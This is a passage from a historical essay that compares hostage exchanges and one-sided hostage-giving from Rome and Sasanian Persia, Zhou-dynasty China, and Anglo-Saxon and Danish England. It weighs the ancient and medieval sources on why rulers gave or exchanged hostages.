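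If Phraates saw his sons as rivals, he had more to fear from their return than from any harm Augustus might do them. Suppose he counted a civil war started by a returning prince as a loss of 20, and saw a one-in-four chance that Augustus would release a prince if the friendship broke down. That would add 5 to his expected loss from a breach, the same as a one-in-two chance that the holder would kill a hostage he valued at 10. Augustus could also carry out this threat more easily than a threat to kill, because sending a prince home to claim a throne would not have looked cruel.

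Holding Phraates' sons let Rome put pressure on him without signing a treaty or giving hostages of its own. He could accept this because he had domestic reasons for wanting his sons out of the country. His case does not show that a king of equal strength would have given hostages without receiving any, just to obtain peace.

### The agreement on the Tigris in 363

In 363 the emperor Julian invaded Persia and died on the campaign. His successor, Jovian, had to bring the army home along the Tigris while the Persians harassed it. Ammianus Marcellinus, a Roman officer with the army, describes the retreat in his history, the *Res Gestae*, which John Rolfe translated in three volumes (1935–1940).

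By his account, the Romans had won almost every battle, but they could not cross the flooded river. Five hundred soldiers swam over at night and killed the Persian guards on the far bank. The engineers then tried to build bridges from inflated animal skins for the rest of the army, but the current was too strong. The army had run out of food.

Shapur also had reasons to settle, and he was the first to send envoys. He had lost many men and more elephants than ever before in his reign. Rome could gather more troops from its provinces, and it had another army in Mesopotamia almost as large as Jovian's.

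Ammianus could not know what Shapur was thinking, and as a Roman officer he had an interest in stressing the enemy's fear. But Shapur offered terms to a starving Roman army and gave hostages of his own, which suggests that he did not want to risk another battle.

His terms were severe. Rome gave up five provinces beyond the Tigris with fifteen fortresses, along with the cities of Nisibis and Singara and the stronghold of Castra Maurorum. The Roman garrisons and the inhabitants of the two cities could leave. Jovian also promised never to help Arsaces, the king of Armenia and a loyal Roman ally, against Persia. In return, the Roman army could go home, and both sides swore to keep the peace for thirty years.

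Each side then gave hostages. Ammianus lists the Roman hostages as Nemota, Victor and Bellovaedius, all tribunes (senior officers) of famous units, though Rolfe notes that the names are corrupt and that there should be four. The Persians gave Bineses, a leading magnate, and three satraps (provincial governors). The Persian hostages probably outranked the Roman ones, although Persia gained far more from the treaty. Both sides could therefore give hostages even when a treaty strongly favored one of them.

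### Why Shapur gave hostages too

Rome and Persia exchanged hostages because both had promises to keep over the same few weeks. Shapur had to let the Roman army leave, and Jovian had to surrender cities that he could reach only if it left safely. If Rome alone had given hostages, its hungry army would have had no guarantee of safe passage through hostile country. Jovian could have kept Nisibis once he was out of danger if Persia alone had given them. The Helvetii and the Sequani exchanged hostages in 58 BC for much the same reason.

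Jovian also had more bargaining power than the Roman commanders at the Caudine Forks, who gave hostages and received none. Ammianus thinks that Jovian could have slipped away to Corduena, a Roman province a hundred miles off, during the four days of negotiations. Ammianus was optimistic, since the army would have had to march 25 miles a day without food and probably under attack. But Shapur could not rule out that the army would escape or fight again before surrendering.

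Ammianus writes that the hostages were meant to prevent breaches of the agreement during the truce. This makes them closer to truce hostages than to treaty hostages, even though they were part of a thirty-year settlement. Their main purpose was probably to keep both sides to the agreement during the withdrawal and the handover.

### The surrender of Nisibis

When the army reached Nisibis, Jovian camped outside. According to Ammianus (*The History, 25.8*, an older translation), he refused to stay in the palace because he was ashamed to be inside an impregnable city while it passed to the enemy. Zosimus writes in *New History 3.33* that the inhabitants begged him not to abandon them. They reminded him that the emperor Constantius had always protected the city, although he had lost three Persian wars.

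The next day Bineses demanded what Jovian had promised. In Rolfe's translation of *Res Gestae*, Bineses enters Nisibis with the emperor's permission, raises the Persian flag on the citadel and tells the people that they must leave. A Roman tribune then handed over the remaining strongholds. Bineses was acting as his king's agent, but he had probably come with the Roman army as a hostage. If so, he could see whether the Romans kept their word and claim the city as soon as they arrived.

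Jovian could have broken the agreement at this point, since his army had escaped and he still controlled Nisibis. Ammianus thought precedent supported doing so, arguing in *Res Gestae* that earlier Romans who swore to shameful treaties in desperate circumstances, as at the Caudine Forks, had gone back to war at once. Edward Gibbon, in his chapter *Reigns of Jovian and Valentinian, Division of the Empire*, agrees that Rome carried out its side faithfully.

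The hostages are unlikely to have been Jovian's only reason. Three or four officers were worth little compared with Nisibis, and in the Republic the Romans had put their reputation for sovereignty ahead of distinguished captives. Jovian also had to worry about rivals at home. His advisers had pressed him to accept Shapur's terms by warning that Procopius, a possible rival with fresh troops, might seize the throne. Procopius had since come to meet him peacefully, but Jovian still had reason to be nervous. On the evening he reached Nisibis, men seized one of his chief secretaries at supper, apparently because a few people had thought him worthy to be emperor. A new war with Persia would have been dangerous for a ruler in that position, whatever happened to the hostages.

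The exchange did not protect Arsaces. The treaty, made between two other rulers, barred him from receiving Roman help, and neither ruler had pledged anything for his safety. The Persians later took him alive and seized a large part of Armenia.

### Parity and the need for security

The agreement of 363 shows that the later Roman Empire, apparently unlike the Republic, would exchange hostages as an equal, at least when its army was in danger and the other side also wanted to avoid a battle. It does not show that such exchanges were usual between the two empires. *The role of hostages in Roman diplomacy with Sasanian Persia* (Lee 1991) is a separate study of the subject.

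Parity alone does not explain the difference between the two transfers. Augustus and Phraates were already at peace, and neither seems to have needed hostages from the other to keep the peace. Jovian and Shapur could still do each other serious harm, and each had to rely on the other's word while the Roman army withdrew.

Ammianus does not record when the hostages of 363 went home. If they were held only until the Romans had withdrawn and handed over the cities, they would have been free within months. The rest of the thirty-year peace would then have depended on the rulers' oaths and their fear of another war.

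## The Zhou king and the lord of Zheng: an exchange that failed in 720 BC

Jovian and Shapur each ruled his own empire when they exchanged hostages. In China, more than a thousand years earlier, King Ping of Zhou exchanged hostages with his vassal and minister, the lord of Zheng. The agreement collapsed when the king died in 720 BC.

Earlier Zhou kings had granted estates to families they trusted, partly as military outposts. The estates grew into states whose rulers still acknowledged the king as overlord but increasingly acted independently. Zheng began as an estate that King Xuan granted to his younger brother in 806 BC. Its second ruler, Duke Wu, helped King Ping move the capital east after the western one fell in 771 BC. According to the translator Eric Henry, the royal domain was by this period no stronger or larger than many of the states beyond it.

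The lords of Zheng also served as the king's chief ministers, which gave them a share in his army. In 722 BC the state of Wei captured a Zheng town on behalf of a rebel's son, and Zheng counter-attacked with the king's troops and those of Guo, another state close to the court. If the lord of Guo replaced the lord of Zheng as minister, Zheng might have to fight those troops.

### The exchange and the grain raids

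The story comes from the chapter on Duke Yin of Lu in the *Zuo Tradition* (*Zuozhuan*), a history of the years 722 to 468 BC arranged around the *Annals* of the state of Lu. The Chinese Text Project has the chapter online in Chinese as *yin gong*. King Ping had begun to divide his favour between Zheng and Guo. Duke Zhuang, who had succeeded Duke Wu as lord of Zheng, resented this, but the king denied it. They then exchanged sons, with the king's son going to Zheng and the duke's son to the Zhou court. Both sons' names are spelled "Hu" in English, but the Chinese characters differ.

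King Ping died in the third month of 720 BC, and the court prepared to hand the government to the lord of Guo. In the fourth month Zhai Zu, a Zheng minister, led troops to take wheat from Wen, in the royal domain. That autumn they took grain from Chengzhou, the king's eastern capital, and Zhou and Zheng became enemies.

The *Annals* record the king's death but neither the exchange nor the raids, so the story depends on the *Zuo Tradition*. *Zuozhuan and Early Chinese Historiography* (Pines, Kern and Luraghi 2024) dates the *Zuo Tradition*'s main compilation to the fifth or fourth century BC. The compilers drew on older histories from several states but worked at least two centuries after King Ping's death. The outline of the quarrel is probably more reliable than the king's reported denial.

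### A hostage whose father had died

The text does not state what either ruler promised. Presumably the king's son guaranteed that Duke Zhuang would keep his position, and the duke's son guaranteed his father's loyalty.

King Ping's death removed most of the first guarantee. 5000yan's *言不由衷 (Words from the Heart)* explains that his successor, King Huan, was his grandson. The hostage in Zheng was therefore the new king's uncle and perhaps a rival for the throne, so King Huan may have cared much less about him than King Ping had. Duke Zhuang would have needed a new hostage from King Huan, but the story doesn't mention one. Rome similarly required Antiochus III to replace most of his hostages every three years.

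Duke Zhuang was still alive, so his son should have remained good security, but the duke raided the royal domain anyway. Taking a harvest was a limited use of force, and Zheng's enemies did the same to Zheng in 719 BC. The duke may have judged that the court would not kill his son over grain, and he seems to have been right. The *Zuo Tradition* places the son at the king's court in 716 BC, four years after the raids, when the lord of Chen offered him a daughter in marriage because he was there. It does not specify whether he was still a hostage.

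It is also unclear who broke the agreement first. Zheng's men took the grain in 720 BC in response to the court's plan to promote the lord of Guo, who did not become a chief minister until 715 BC by the *Zuo Tradition*'s dating. If King Ping had promised only that he himself would not favour Guo, his successor's plan did not breach the agreement.

### The objection to hostages

The *Zuo Tradition* ends the story with a comment from the "noble man", an unnamed commentator who judges events throughout the work. He argues that hostages are useless if good faith does not come from within. He adds that two parties who act with consideration for each other and bind themselves by ritual propriety need no hostages, because nobody could come between them.

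Consideration, *shu*, means judging what another person would want by what you would want yourself. Ritual propriety, *li*, covered the conduct that people of different ranks owed each other, including court visits, gifts and mourning. The noble man supports his argument by comparing it to religious offerings, saying that wild water plants cooked in ordinary pots with water from a puddle are good enough for spirits and kings if the person offering them is sincere. He cites four poems from the *Classic of Poetry* as further examples of good faith.

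This is nearly the opposite of the reasoning in Schelling and Raub, for whom a pledge works because losing it would hurt. The noble man thinks that an expensive offering is no more sincere than a cheap one, and he applies the same standard to sons given as hostages. His criticism fits King Ping well, because in the story the king really was favouring Guo and used his son to support a false denial. Hostages could not make the king prefer Duke Zhuang, even if they gave him more to lose by dismissing the duke.

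The objection goes too far as a general rule, since hostages are most useful where good faith is in doubt. The agreement also seems to have held until King Ping died. The *Zuo Tradition* gives no date for the exchange, so it may have held for several years or only a few months.

Zhou and Zheng soon had a chance to try the alternative. In 717 BC Duke Zhuang made his first visit to King Huan's court, as propriety required, and the king received him rudely. One of the king's own ministers warned him that this would discourage other lords from coming. In 712 BC the king took four pieces of land from Zheng and gave it 12 others that he did not control. One of them was Wen, whose wheat Zheng's men had taken eight years earlier. The noble man calls this a failure of consideration, because the king had given away land he could not hold himself, and concludes that the king would lose Zheng.

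Ritual therefore shared a weakness with hostages, because it depended on both sides continuing to behave well. But Duke Zhuang could learn more about the relationship from each court visit than from the hostages at the two courts. He could tell from his cold reception in 717 BC what the king thought of him, well before the king acted on it.

The date of this verdict on hostages is uncertain. Pines and colleagues think that later editors expanded the noble man's comments. At least one comment appears fairly early, because it predicts that the state of Qin will never march east again, which nobody would have written after Qin resumed its expansion in the 360s BC. The remarks on King Ping's exchange may reflect centuries of experience with hostages that neither the king nor Duke Zhuang had.

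### Exchanged and unilateral hostages in early China

In *Hostages in Chinese History* (1952), Yang Lien-sheng distinguishes hostages exchanged to secure friendly relations from unilateral hostages given to guarantee loyalty. King Ping's agreement does not fit this scheme easily. A king who doubted his vassal would be expected to demand a unilateral hostage, but King Ping agreed to an exchange, which suited two independent states.

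The exchange is the first on record from the Spring and Autumn period (770 to 453 BC), so it had no established custom to follow or break. Both of Yang's types appear later. In 597 BC the southern state of Chu besieged Zheng for three months and forced it to submit. Zheng gave its ruler's brother as a hostage, while Chu sent an officer to swear the covenant but gave no hostage. In the Warring States period that followed, the north-eastern state of Yan sent a hostage to its nomadic neighbours.

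Duke Yuan of Song also exchanged hostages with his own subjects, in 522 BC. The Hua and Xiang families had rebelled and seized his heir and two other princes. The duke took three of their sons, and the two sides swore a covenant that made all six men hostages. According to the *Zuo Tradition*, the duke and his wife went to the Hua house every day to see that the princes were fed. That winter the duke killed his three hostages and attacked the families. One rebel leader wanted to kill the heir in return, but Hua Hai objected that nobody would take in exiles who had killed their ruler's son, and he sent the princes home.

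Duke Yuan killed his hostages even though the rebels still held his heir, but Hua Hai spared the princes even after his own son was dead. The princes' rank protected them, because the rebels needed shelter from another ruler and no ruler wanted to encourage the murder of princes. King Ping's son may have had similar protection in Zheng, whose lord still needed the king's authority. If so, the exchange was less equal than it looked, since Duke Zhuang could put little pressure on the king with a hostage he did not dare to harm.

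### What King Ping lost by exchanging

Still, by giving a hostage to his vassal, King Ping suggested that he was no longer Zheng's superior, a problem that does not arise between equals. Taking hostages could prove that a ruler was an overlord, as in Ireland. The 12th-century scholar Lü Zuqian objected on these grounds, arguing that hostage exchanges were for neighbouring states. In his view, the exchange turned a king and his vassal into merely two lords. He also blamed the *Zuo Tradition* for naming Zhou and Zheng side by side as if they had the same rank.

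The wording supports his complaint. The noble man calls Zhou and Zheng "two states" and discusses what would secure good faith between them, without mentioning that Zheng owed Zhou obedience.

On Lü's reading, the exchange failed because it destroyed the authority that had kept Zheng loyal. A minister has to please a king who can dismiss him, but if he holds the king's son, he can treat his post as something the king owes him. This would explain why Duke Zhuang reacted to the plan to promote the lord of Guo as if the king had broken a treaty, even though kings ordinarily chose their own ministers.

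The two readings overlap because ritual propriety depended on rank. If the king had followed the noble man's advice, he would have behaved as a king and expected Zheng to behave as a vassal, and neither would have sent a son to the other. But the readings differ on whether an honest king should have agreed to exchange hostages. He could have done so safely if the problem was a lack of good faith, but he should have refused if the damage came from the loss of rank.

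Lü probably exaggerated how much the exchange itself lowered the king's rank. The king was already plainly weak, and the exchange made this visible to everyone. In the autumn of 720 BC the court had to ask Lu for contributions to King Ping's funeral, and a king strong enough to dismiss Duke Zhuang would not have needed to reassure him by giving a son as a hostage.

Other rulers also continued to value royal approval. In 719 BC Zhouyu, who had murdered the ruler of Wei and taken his place, wanted to secure his position. The elder statesman Shi Que told him that an audience with the king would achieve this and that the lord of Chen could arrange one. The advice was a trap, and the people of Chen arrested Zhouyu when he arrived. The trap worked only because Zhouyu still valued the king's recognition enough to travel for it, a year after Zheng's men had carried off the royal grain.

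Zheng used the king's authority too. In 714 BC Duke Zhuang, still one of the king's chief ministers, attacked Song in the king's name because its ruler had failed to attend court. The duke gained more from serving a respected king than from humiliating him, and this probably kept the duke at court longer than the hostages did.

### The battle of 707 BC

King Huan eventually took away the duke's remaining authority, and the duke stopped attending court. In the autumn of 707 BC the king led an army against Zheng, with troops from Chen, Cai and Wei. The lord of Guo commanded the right wing.

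The armies met at Xuge. On an adviser's suggestion, the Zheng army first attacked the troops from Chen, which was in political turmoil. The Chen troops fled, then those from Cai and Wei, and the Zheng forces closed in on the king's own troops in the centre. An archer shot the king in the shoulder and asked to pursue him, but Duke Zhuang refused, saying that he had only wanted to save his state and would not dare to bully the Son of Heaven. That night he sent Zhai Zu, who had led the grain raids 13 years earlier, to ask after the king's health.

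The *Zuo Tradition* mentions neither hostage in its account of the battle. By then the duke's son was back in Zheng and had married the bride from Chen, so the king no longer held anyone whose safety could restrain the duke. The duke no longer had reason to fear the king's army either, but he still showed the king the formal respect due to a superior. Zheng continued to find the kings useful. In 675 BC a usurper drove King Hui out of the royal domain, and the king took refuge in Zheng. In the story that Henry translates, the lord of Zheng consulted the duke of Guo, whose state had once been Zheng's rival at court, about restoring the king to his throne.

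## England, 876 to 1052: hostages as power shifted

King Ping gave a hostage to his vassal because he was too weak to dismiss him. English rulers received, gave and exchanged hostages as the balance of power shifted several times between the ninth and eleventh centuries.

A large Danish army landed in 865 and had beaten Northumbria and East Anglia by 870. In 874 it drove out the king of Mercia and replaced him with Ceolwulf, one of his thegns (noble followers). Ceolwulf swore oaths to the Danes, gave them hostages and promised them military service. Olsson thinks the hostages had to be available whenever the army wanted them, an arrangement he calls the "disposable hostage".

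The main source is the Anglo-Saxon Chronicle, a set of Old English annals first compiled under Alfred, king of Wessex. It calls Ceolwulf a foolish king's thegn, but his charters show him acting independently with the consent of Mercian bishops and nobles, according to dot-domesday's *Wessex Part Three*, a web history built on translated sources. Even so, he was in no position to ask for hostages from the army that had made him king.

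### Alfred's three settlements

Wessex was now the only major English kingdom the Danes had not subdued. Late in 875 their army slipped past Alfred's troops and occupied Wareham, in Dorset. Alfred made peace with them in 876. The Danes gave him as hostages the men they most honoured after their king, and swore on a holy ring to leave Wessex soon. Their mounted troops then left Wareham at night and rode to Exeter, still inside Alfred's kingdom. The Chronicle does not record what Alfred did with the hostages.

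In 877 a storm off Swanage destroyed 120 ships of the Danish fleet as it sailed west. Alfred chased the Danes on horseback but could not catch them before they reached the fortress at Exeter. They gave him as many hostages as he wanted, swore great oaths and kept the peace. Michael Swanton translates the Old English word for these hostages, *foregisl*, as "prime hostages" (Ashmolean, *Anglo-Saxon Chronicles from 887 AD*). Lavelle tentatively translates it as "preliminary hostage", so it may describe the stage of the negotiations rather than the men's rank.

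Olsson reports that Lavelle suspects that the Chronicle exaggerates the number of hostages, because it is unclear whether Alfred had the upper hand. The Danes had lost much of their fleet, but Alfred could not reach them behind their walls.

At harvest time the Danes moved into Mercia, kept part of it and left the rest to Ceolwulf. The hostages he had given them had not protected his kingdom. In midwinter the army attacked Wessex again, seized the royal estate at Chippenham and drove Alfred into the marshes of Somerset. The attack broke the agreement made at Exeter if the Danes had promised lasting peace, but not if they had promised only to leave.

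Alfred gathered a new army after Easter 878, defeated the Danes at Edington and besieged the survivors for 14 days. The starving Danes asked for peace. According to *Asser's Life of King Alfred*, they offered the king as many named hostages as he wished and asked for none in return. Asser, a Welsh monk at Alfred's court, adds that they had never before made peace with anyone on such terms.

They also swore to leave Wessex, and their king, Guthrum, promised to accept baptism. This time the Danes kept all their promises. Guthrum came to Alfred three weeks later with 30 of his best men, and Alfred became his godfather and adopted him as a son. Guthrum stayed with him for 12 nights after the baptism and received generous gifts. His army moved to Cirencester, in Mercia, and then settled in East Anglia, where he ruled as king.

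Hostages alone cannot explain why this agreement lasted when the one at Wareham had failed quickly, since Alfred received them both times. In 878 the Danes had just lost a battle and had no food. Guthrum also made his promise in person and gained Alfred as a godfather.

The army's structure may also have mattered. Olsson describes it as a collection of groups under leaders with different interests, and three kings had led the part that spent 875 at Cambridge. A hostage dear to one leader might not have restrained the others.

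### What the Danes usually did

Asser's remark about 878 is hard to reconcile with the Chronicle, which records that the Danes gave hostages in 876 and 877 and mentions none from Alfred. If those agreements were also one-way, the terms of 878 were not new.

One explanation is that Alfred had given hostages before and the Chronicle's compilers left this out. Asser's remark is more believable as evidence of earlier exchanges because he does not seem to have intended it as such. He wrote to praise the king and had no obvious reason to suggest that Alfred had once sent hostages to pagans.

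Asser's account of the Danes' flight from Wareham may show that Alfred gave them hostages. In the Latin text, the Danes kill the king's horsemen as they leave. Simon Keynes and Michael Lapidge, in their 1983 translation, emend "horsemen" to "hostages", which would mean that Alfred had given hostages and the Danes killed them when they broke the peace. This would be important evidence, but it depends on the emendation.

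Asser may instead have exaggerated. The Chronicle also says the Danes had refused to swear the ring oath of 876 to any other nation. According to Olsson, Asser made a similar claim about that oath, although he has them swear on Christian relics. Describing two concessions in three years as unprecedented seems like a writer's habit. Asser may also have been struck by the combination of terms in 878, under which Alfred could name as many hostages as he liked.

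Even if Asser was right, he said only that the Danes had never given hostages without receiving any. They could still have received hostages without giving any, as they certainly did from Ceolwulf in 874. Olsson gives an earlier example from 809, when Thrasco, ruler of the Slavic Obotrites, gave his son to the Danish king Godfred. The Danes therefore probably took hostages without giving any when they could defeat an enemy, and exchanged them otherwise.

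If Alfred did give hostages in 876 or 877, the Chronicle records an exchange as one-way giving. Historians would then have to allow for exchanges that chroniclers knew about but recorded from only one side, as well as those they never heard of. The Medieval Sourcebook's version of the 878 entry shows how easily this could happen. It mentions the Danes' hostages and oaths but does not say whether Alfred gave any. Only Asser does.

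### Later Danish promises and the Frankish reversal

The peace of 878 did not last. In 885 the East Anglian Danes helped another Viking force raiding south of the Thames. Guthrum died in 890, and two years later two new armies landed in Kent. Alfred wanted the Danes already living in England to stay out of the war. Those in Northumbria gave him their word, and those in East Anglia also gave him six hostages. According to dot-domesday, both groups soon joined the raids.

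The new armies had made a breach more attractive, because the settled Danes could now share in the plunder while Alfred was busy elsewhere. The Danes may also have had little fear that Alfred would harm their hostages. In 893 English troops captured the wife and two sons of Hæsten, who led one of the new armies and had broken an agreement with Alfred. The king released them because he was godfather to one boy and his son-in-law was godfather to the other. They were captives rather than hostages, so their release does not prove that he would have spared hostages, but it suggests that he was reluctant to punish children for their father's bad faith.

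Across the Channel, the direction of hostage giving changed for longer. In 815, troops of the Frankish emperor Louis the Pious entered Danish territory and forced the local people to give hostages. The Franks began giving hostages to the Vikings when Louis's sons went to war over the empire after his death in 840.

As their enemies became harder to resist, Frankish rulers had to offer security that they had once demanded. This change did not require a new idea of what hostages were for. The reversal is consistent with explanations based on either rank or bargaining power, but it rules out the idea that particular peoples gave or received hostages by custom.

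### Swein's hostages in 1013

In 1013 Swein Forkbeard, king of Denmark, came to conquer England, which was by then one kingdom under Æthelred II. He sailed up the Trent to Gainsborough, where Earl Uhtred of Northumbria submitted to him, as did the people of Lindsey and the Five Boroughs, a group of towns in an area Danes had settled. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, they gave him hostages from every shire, whom he later entrusted to his son Cnut.

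According to the Chronicle, Oxford, Winchester and the nobles of the south-west also submitted and gave hostages. London held out at first, then gave hostages because its people feared that Swein would destroy them. Each community that gave in left the others with fewer allies, so Swein could demand hostages from the whole country without facing all of it at once. Æthelred fled to Normandy. The Chronicle mentions no Danish hostages in English hands.

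Swein died on 3 February 1014. His fleet chose Cnut as king, but the English councillors invited Æthelred back on condition that he govern more justly than before. Æthelred and the councillors exchanged pledges of friendship and declared every Danish king an outlaw, even though Cnut still held the hostages. The English may have thought their promises had ended with Swein's death, much as King Ping's death left Duke Zhuang with a doubtful guarantee.

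The people of Lindsey stood by Cnut and agreed to give him horses and go raiding with him. Æthelred arrived before they were ready and killed everyone his army could reach. Cnut abandoned them and sailed south. According to the Chronicle passage in dot-domesday's *The Vikings Return*, he stopped at Sandwich, put ashore the hostages given to his father, and cut off their hands, ears and noses.

Matthew Firth asks in The Postgrad Chronicles (2017) whether Cnut was unusually brutal or acted within the norms of his time. Kosto found that those who held hostages in the Middle Ages rarely executed them, and Cnut mutilated his hostages but did not kill them. Mutilating a whole group was still exceptional, however, and some of the victims may well have come from Lindsey, which had kept its promise to him.

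The punishment came too late to stop the English from restoring Æthelred. Cnut may have maimed the hostages with his next invasion in mind, because they would show people in England that he carried out his threats. King Stephen lacked this reputation when he held John Marshal's son. Cnut returned in 1015, and Wessex submitted, gave him hostages and supplied his army with horses. Fear of another mutilation may have helped persuade Wessex, but Æthelred was also ill, and Eadric, the powerful ealdorman (royal governor) of Mercia, had just joined Cnut with 40 ships.

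Giving hostages did not protect Uhtred. He had been fighting Cnut, but when the Danish army approached York in 1016 he went home, submitted and gave hostages. Cnut's side killed him on Eadric's advice, and Cnut gave his earldom to a Norwegian. Two centuries earlier, Godfred had similarly received Thrasco's son as a hostage and then sent men who murdered Thrasco. Both men had given hostages to guarantee their loyalty but had no guarantee of their own safety.

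### Edmund and Cnut in 1016

Æthelred died on 23 April 1016. The Londoners chose his son Edmund Ironside as king, while many nobles and bishops accepted Cnut. Edmund raised one army after another and forced the Danes to break off their siege of London. On 18 October Cnut defeated Edmund heavily at Assandun, in Essex, after Eadric, who had returned to the English side, fled with his men.

Cnut followed Edmund to Gloucestershire, where Eadric and the other councillors advised the kings to make peace. The Chronicle reports that "they gave hostages between them". The kings then met at Olney, an island in the Severn. Florence of Worcester, a later chronicler, adds that they crossed to it in fishing boats, Edmund from the west bank and Cnut from the east.

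Cnut had won the last battle but could not be sure of winning the war. Edmund had already recovered from several setbacks, and London had survived repeated attacks. If Cnut had demanded hostages without giving any, Edmund might have gone back to Wessex to raise another army. The two kings' councillors also wanted a settlement, and Eadric, who had often changed sides, had good reason to prefer one that both kings accepted.

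The Chronicle mentions the hostages before it mentions the meeting, so they may have been truce hostages who guaranteed that both kings would leave the island alive. It does not record who they were or how long they stayed. If they went home after the meeting, the division of the kingdom depended on the kings' oaths and their remaining armies.

Edmund kept Wessex and Cnut took the land north of the Thames (Mercia in some versions of the Chronicle, "the north" in another). The English also had to pay Cnut's army, and London bought a separate peace. Like Jovian and Shapur in 363, the two kings exchanged hostages under a treaty that favoured one of them.

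Edmund died on 30 November, six weeks after Assandun, and Cnut took the whole kingdom. The Chronicle gives no cause of death, but later writers alleged murder. Lavelle's *Cnut, King of the English, 1017–19* explains that in 1017 Cnut kept Wessex for himself and entrusted East Anglia to Thorkell, Mercia to Eadric and Northumbria to Eric.

Any hostages Cnut had given could no longer restrain him much, because the king who might have punished a breach was dead and his sons were infants. The partition had also given each king a strong reason to want the other dead. Hostages were poor protection against a secret killing, because it was much harder to prove than an invasion.

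### Edward and Godwin in 1051 and 1052

Edward the Confessor, another of Æthelred's sons, became king in 1042. His father-in-law, Godwin, earl of Wessex, was the most powerful nobleman in England. In 1051 followers of Count Eustace of Boulogne, a visitor to Edward's court, fought the people of Dover, and men died on both sides. Edward wanted Godwin to punish the town. Godwin refused, and he and his sons Harold and Swein brought troops to Gloucestershire, where the king was staying. The earls of Mercia and Northumbria came to support Edward.

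The fullest accounts of these events are in versions D and E of the Chronicle. In D, some of the king's supporters thought a battle would be folly, because most of England's leading men were in the two armies and their deaths would open the country to its enemies. They therefore arranged for both sides to give hostages and for Godwin to answer the charges against him at a meeting in London. In E, the king offers both sides God's peace and his full friendship, but there is no mention of hostages at this stage.

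By the time Godwin reached Southwark, across the river from London, many of his men had left him. Edward required the thegns who served Godwin's family to transfer their allegiance to him, and outlawed Swein. In E, Godwin asked for safe conduct and hostages so that he could enter and leave the meeting safely. Edward ordered him to come with only 12 men. Godwin asked again, but Edward refused the hostages and gave him five days to leave the country. D mentions neither request and has Godwin escape by night.

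Together, the two versions suggest that Edward gave hostages while the armies were evenly matched and refused once Godwin had become weak. But each event appears in only one version, the exchange in D and the refusal in E. E draws on a source from Canterbury, in Godwin's earldom, and is more sympathetic to him, so its writer had a reason to stress that the king denied him a fair hearing. D's writer had less reason to favour Godwin and confirms that his support was disappearing, which makes the refusal plausible.

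Godwin needed hostages more at Southwark than he had in Gloucestershire, because he could no longer fight his way out. Edward had less need to give them for the same reason. He could exile Godwin without a battle, and a promise of safety would only have helped the earl defend himself.

Godwin went to Flanders and Harold to Ireland. They returned with ships in 1052, gathered supporters along the south coast and sailed up the Thames to Southwark. Edward had about 50 ships and an army on the opposite bank, but his men were reluctant to fight other Englishmen. According to E, Bishop Stigand and other negotiators arranged for both sides to give hostages. C and D record only a truce. The accounts are compatible, since hostages could have secured a truce, but only E is direct evidence for an exchange.

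A council then restored Godwin and his sons, apart from Swein, to everything they had held. Swein had gone on a pilgrimage to Jerusalem and died on the way home. Edward took back Godwin's daughter Edith as queen. The council outlawed many of Edward's French followers, and the Norman archbishop of Canterbury, Robert, fled abroad.

Eadmer, a Canterbury monk who wrote in the early 12th century, describes terms that were better for Edward. In his account, the king would make peace only if Godwin gave hostages, so the earl handed over his son Wulfnoth and his grandson Hakon, and Edward sent them to Duke William in Normandy. Edward was hardly strong enough to insist on this in autumn 1052. It is more likely that Godwin gave the two boys in 1051, either in the exchange that D describes or as he lost support, and that Robert took them with him when he fled.

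Eadmer also says that Harold went to Normandy in about 1064 to try to recover the hostages. William let Hakon go but kept Wulfnoth, although Godwin, whose conduct they had guaranteed, had died in 1053.

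## Truces, meetings and safe passage: short exchanges

Earl Godwin asked King Edward for hostages at Southwark in 1051 so that he could attend a meeting and leave safely. Truce hostages secured simple promises such as safe passage. Within hours or days, everyone could see whether the side that gave them had kept its word, and if it had, the hostages went home.

Olsson thinks hostage exchanges were common in short ceasefires, and adds that one side or both could also give hostages to protect travelling envoys. Which side gave hostages for a meeting depended on who wanted the meeting, who had to enter the other's territory, and who was winning the war.

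### When the weaker general asked to talk

At ancient conferences, the weaker general usually gave the hostage because he needed the talks more than his opponent did, as Walker explains in *Meaning and Purpose of Hostageship in the Greco-Roman World*. The hostage guaranteed only that the general would not use the conference for an ambush.

In 172 BC, shortly before his war with Rome, Perseus of Macedon met the Roman envoy Quintus Marcius Philippus. Two of the king's closest companions, Pantauchus and Hippias, served as hostages for the good conduct of his retinue. No ancient author describes their release, but they must have returned, since they negotiated Perseus's alliance with Genthius four years later.

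During a Roman civil war, Sulla brought his army back from the East to fight the government in Rome, which followers of the dead general Marius controlled. In 83 BC he gave hostages to one of their commanders, the consul Scipio, for a truce and a conference. Another Marian general then broke the truce, and Scipio sent Sulla's hostages back. *The Termination of Hostageship* includes no other explicitly recorded return of hostages given for a conference.

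Scipio had no good reason to keep the hostages, because Sulla had not broken his promise. But the hostages had not prevented the breach, which came from Scipio's own side. Walker does not mention any hostages from Scipio. Even if Scipio gave some, they might not have restrained a colleague who commanded his own troops.

Walker cites this conference as an example of her pattern, but Sulla was hardly desperate. Scipio's army soon defected to him, and he won the war the following year. A general could also ask for talks in the hope of gaining something, and might still have to give hostages to get a cautious opponent to attend.

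A refusal to give a hostage could also reveal a ruler's intentions. In 272 BC the kings Antigonus Gonatas and Pyrrhus were fighting near the Greek city of Argos, which asked both for hostages in the hope of arranging a truce. Only Antigonus gave one, though Pyrrhus would have lost little by giving a hostage for a few days if he had meant to leave Argos alone. Pyrrhus then attacked the city and died in the street fighting.

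### Hostages for a visitor

In 44 BC the stronger side gave the hostages. Julius Caesar's assassins had occupied the Capitoline, a steep hill in the middle of Rome. Caesar's fellow consul Mark Antony was still in office, and his ally Lepidus had soldiers in the city. The assassins refused to come down until they had Antony's young son Antyllus as a hostage, and Lepidus gave a son as well. Walker mentions no hostages from the assassins.

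The assassins could make this demand because they could stay on the hill. Once they came down, Lepidus's soldiers could kill them, and the boys were security against that. Only one side gave hostages, but each side now had people within the other's reach.

Antyllus survived this agreement. He died 14 years later, when Octavian, Caesar's heir, had him killed after defeating Antony in a later civil war.

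In 994 the English king Æthelred also gave hostages to bring an opponent to a meeting. Olaf Tryggvason, a Norwegian leader, and Swein Forkbeard of Denmark had attacked London and then raided the south-east. The English agreed to pay them 16,000 pounds, and the raiders spent the winter at Southampton. Æthelred sent a bishop and an ealdorman to fetch Olaf, and the English sent hostages to the ships.

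The envoys brought Olaf to Andover, where the king sponsored him at his confirmation (a church ceremony for someone already baptised) and gave him gifts. Olaf promised never to return to England as an enemy and, according to the Anglo-Saxon Chronicle, kept his promise.

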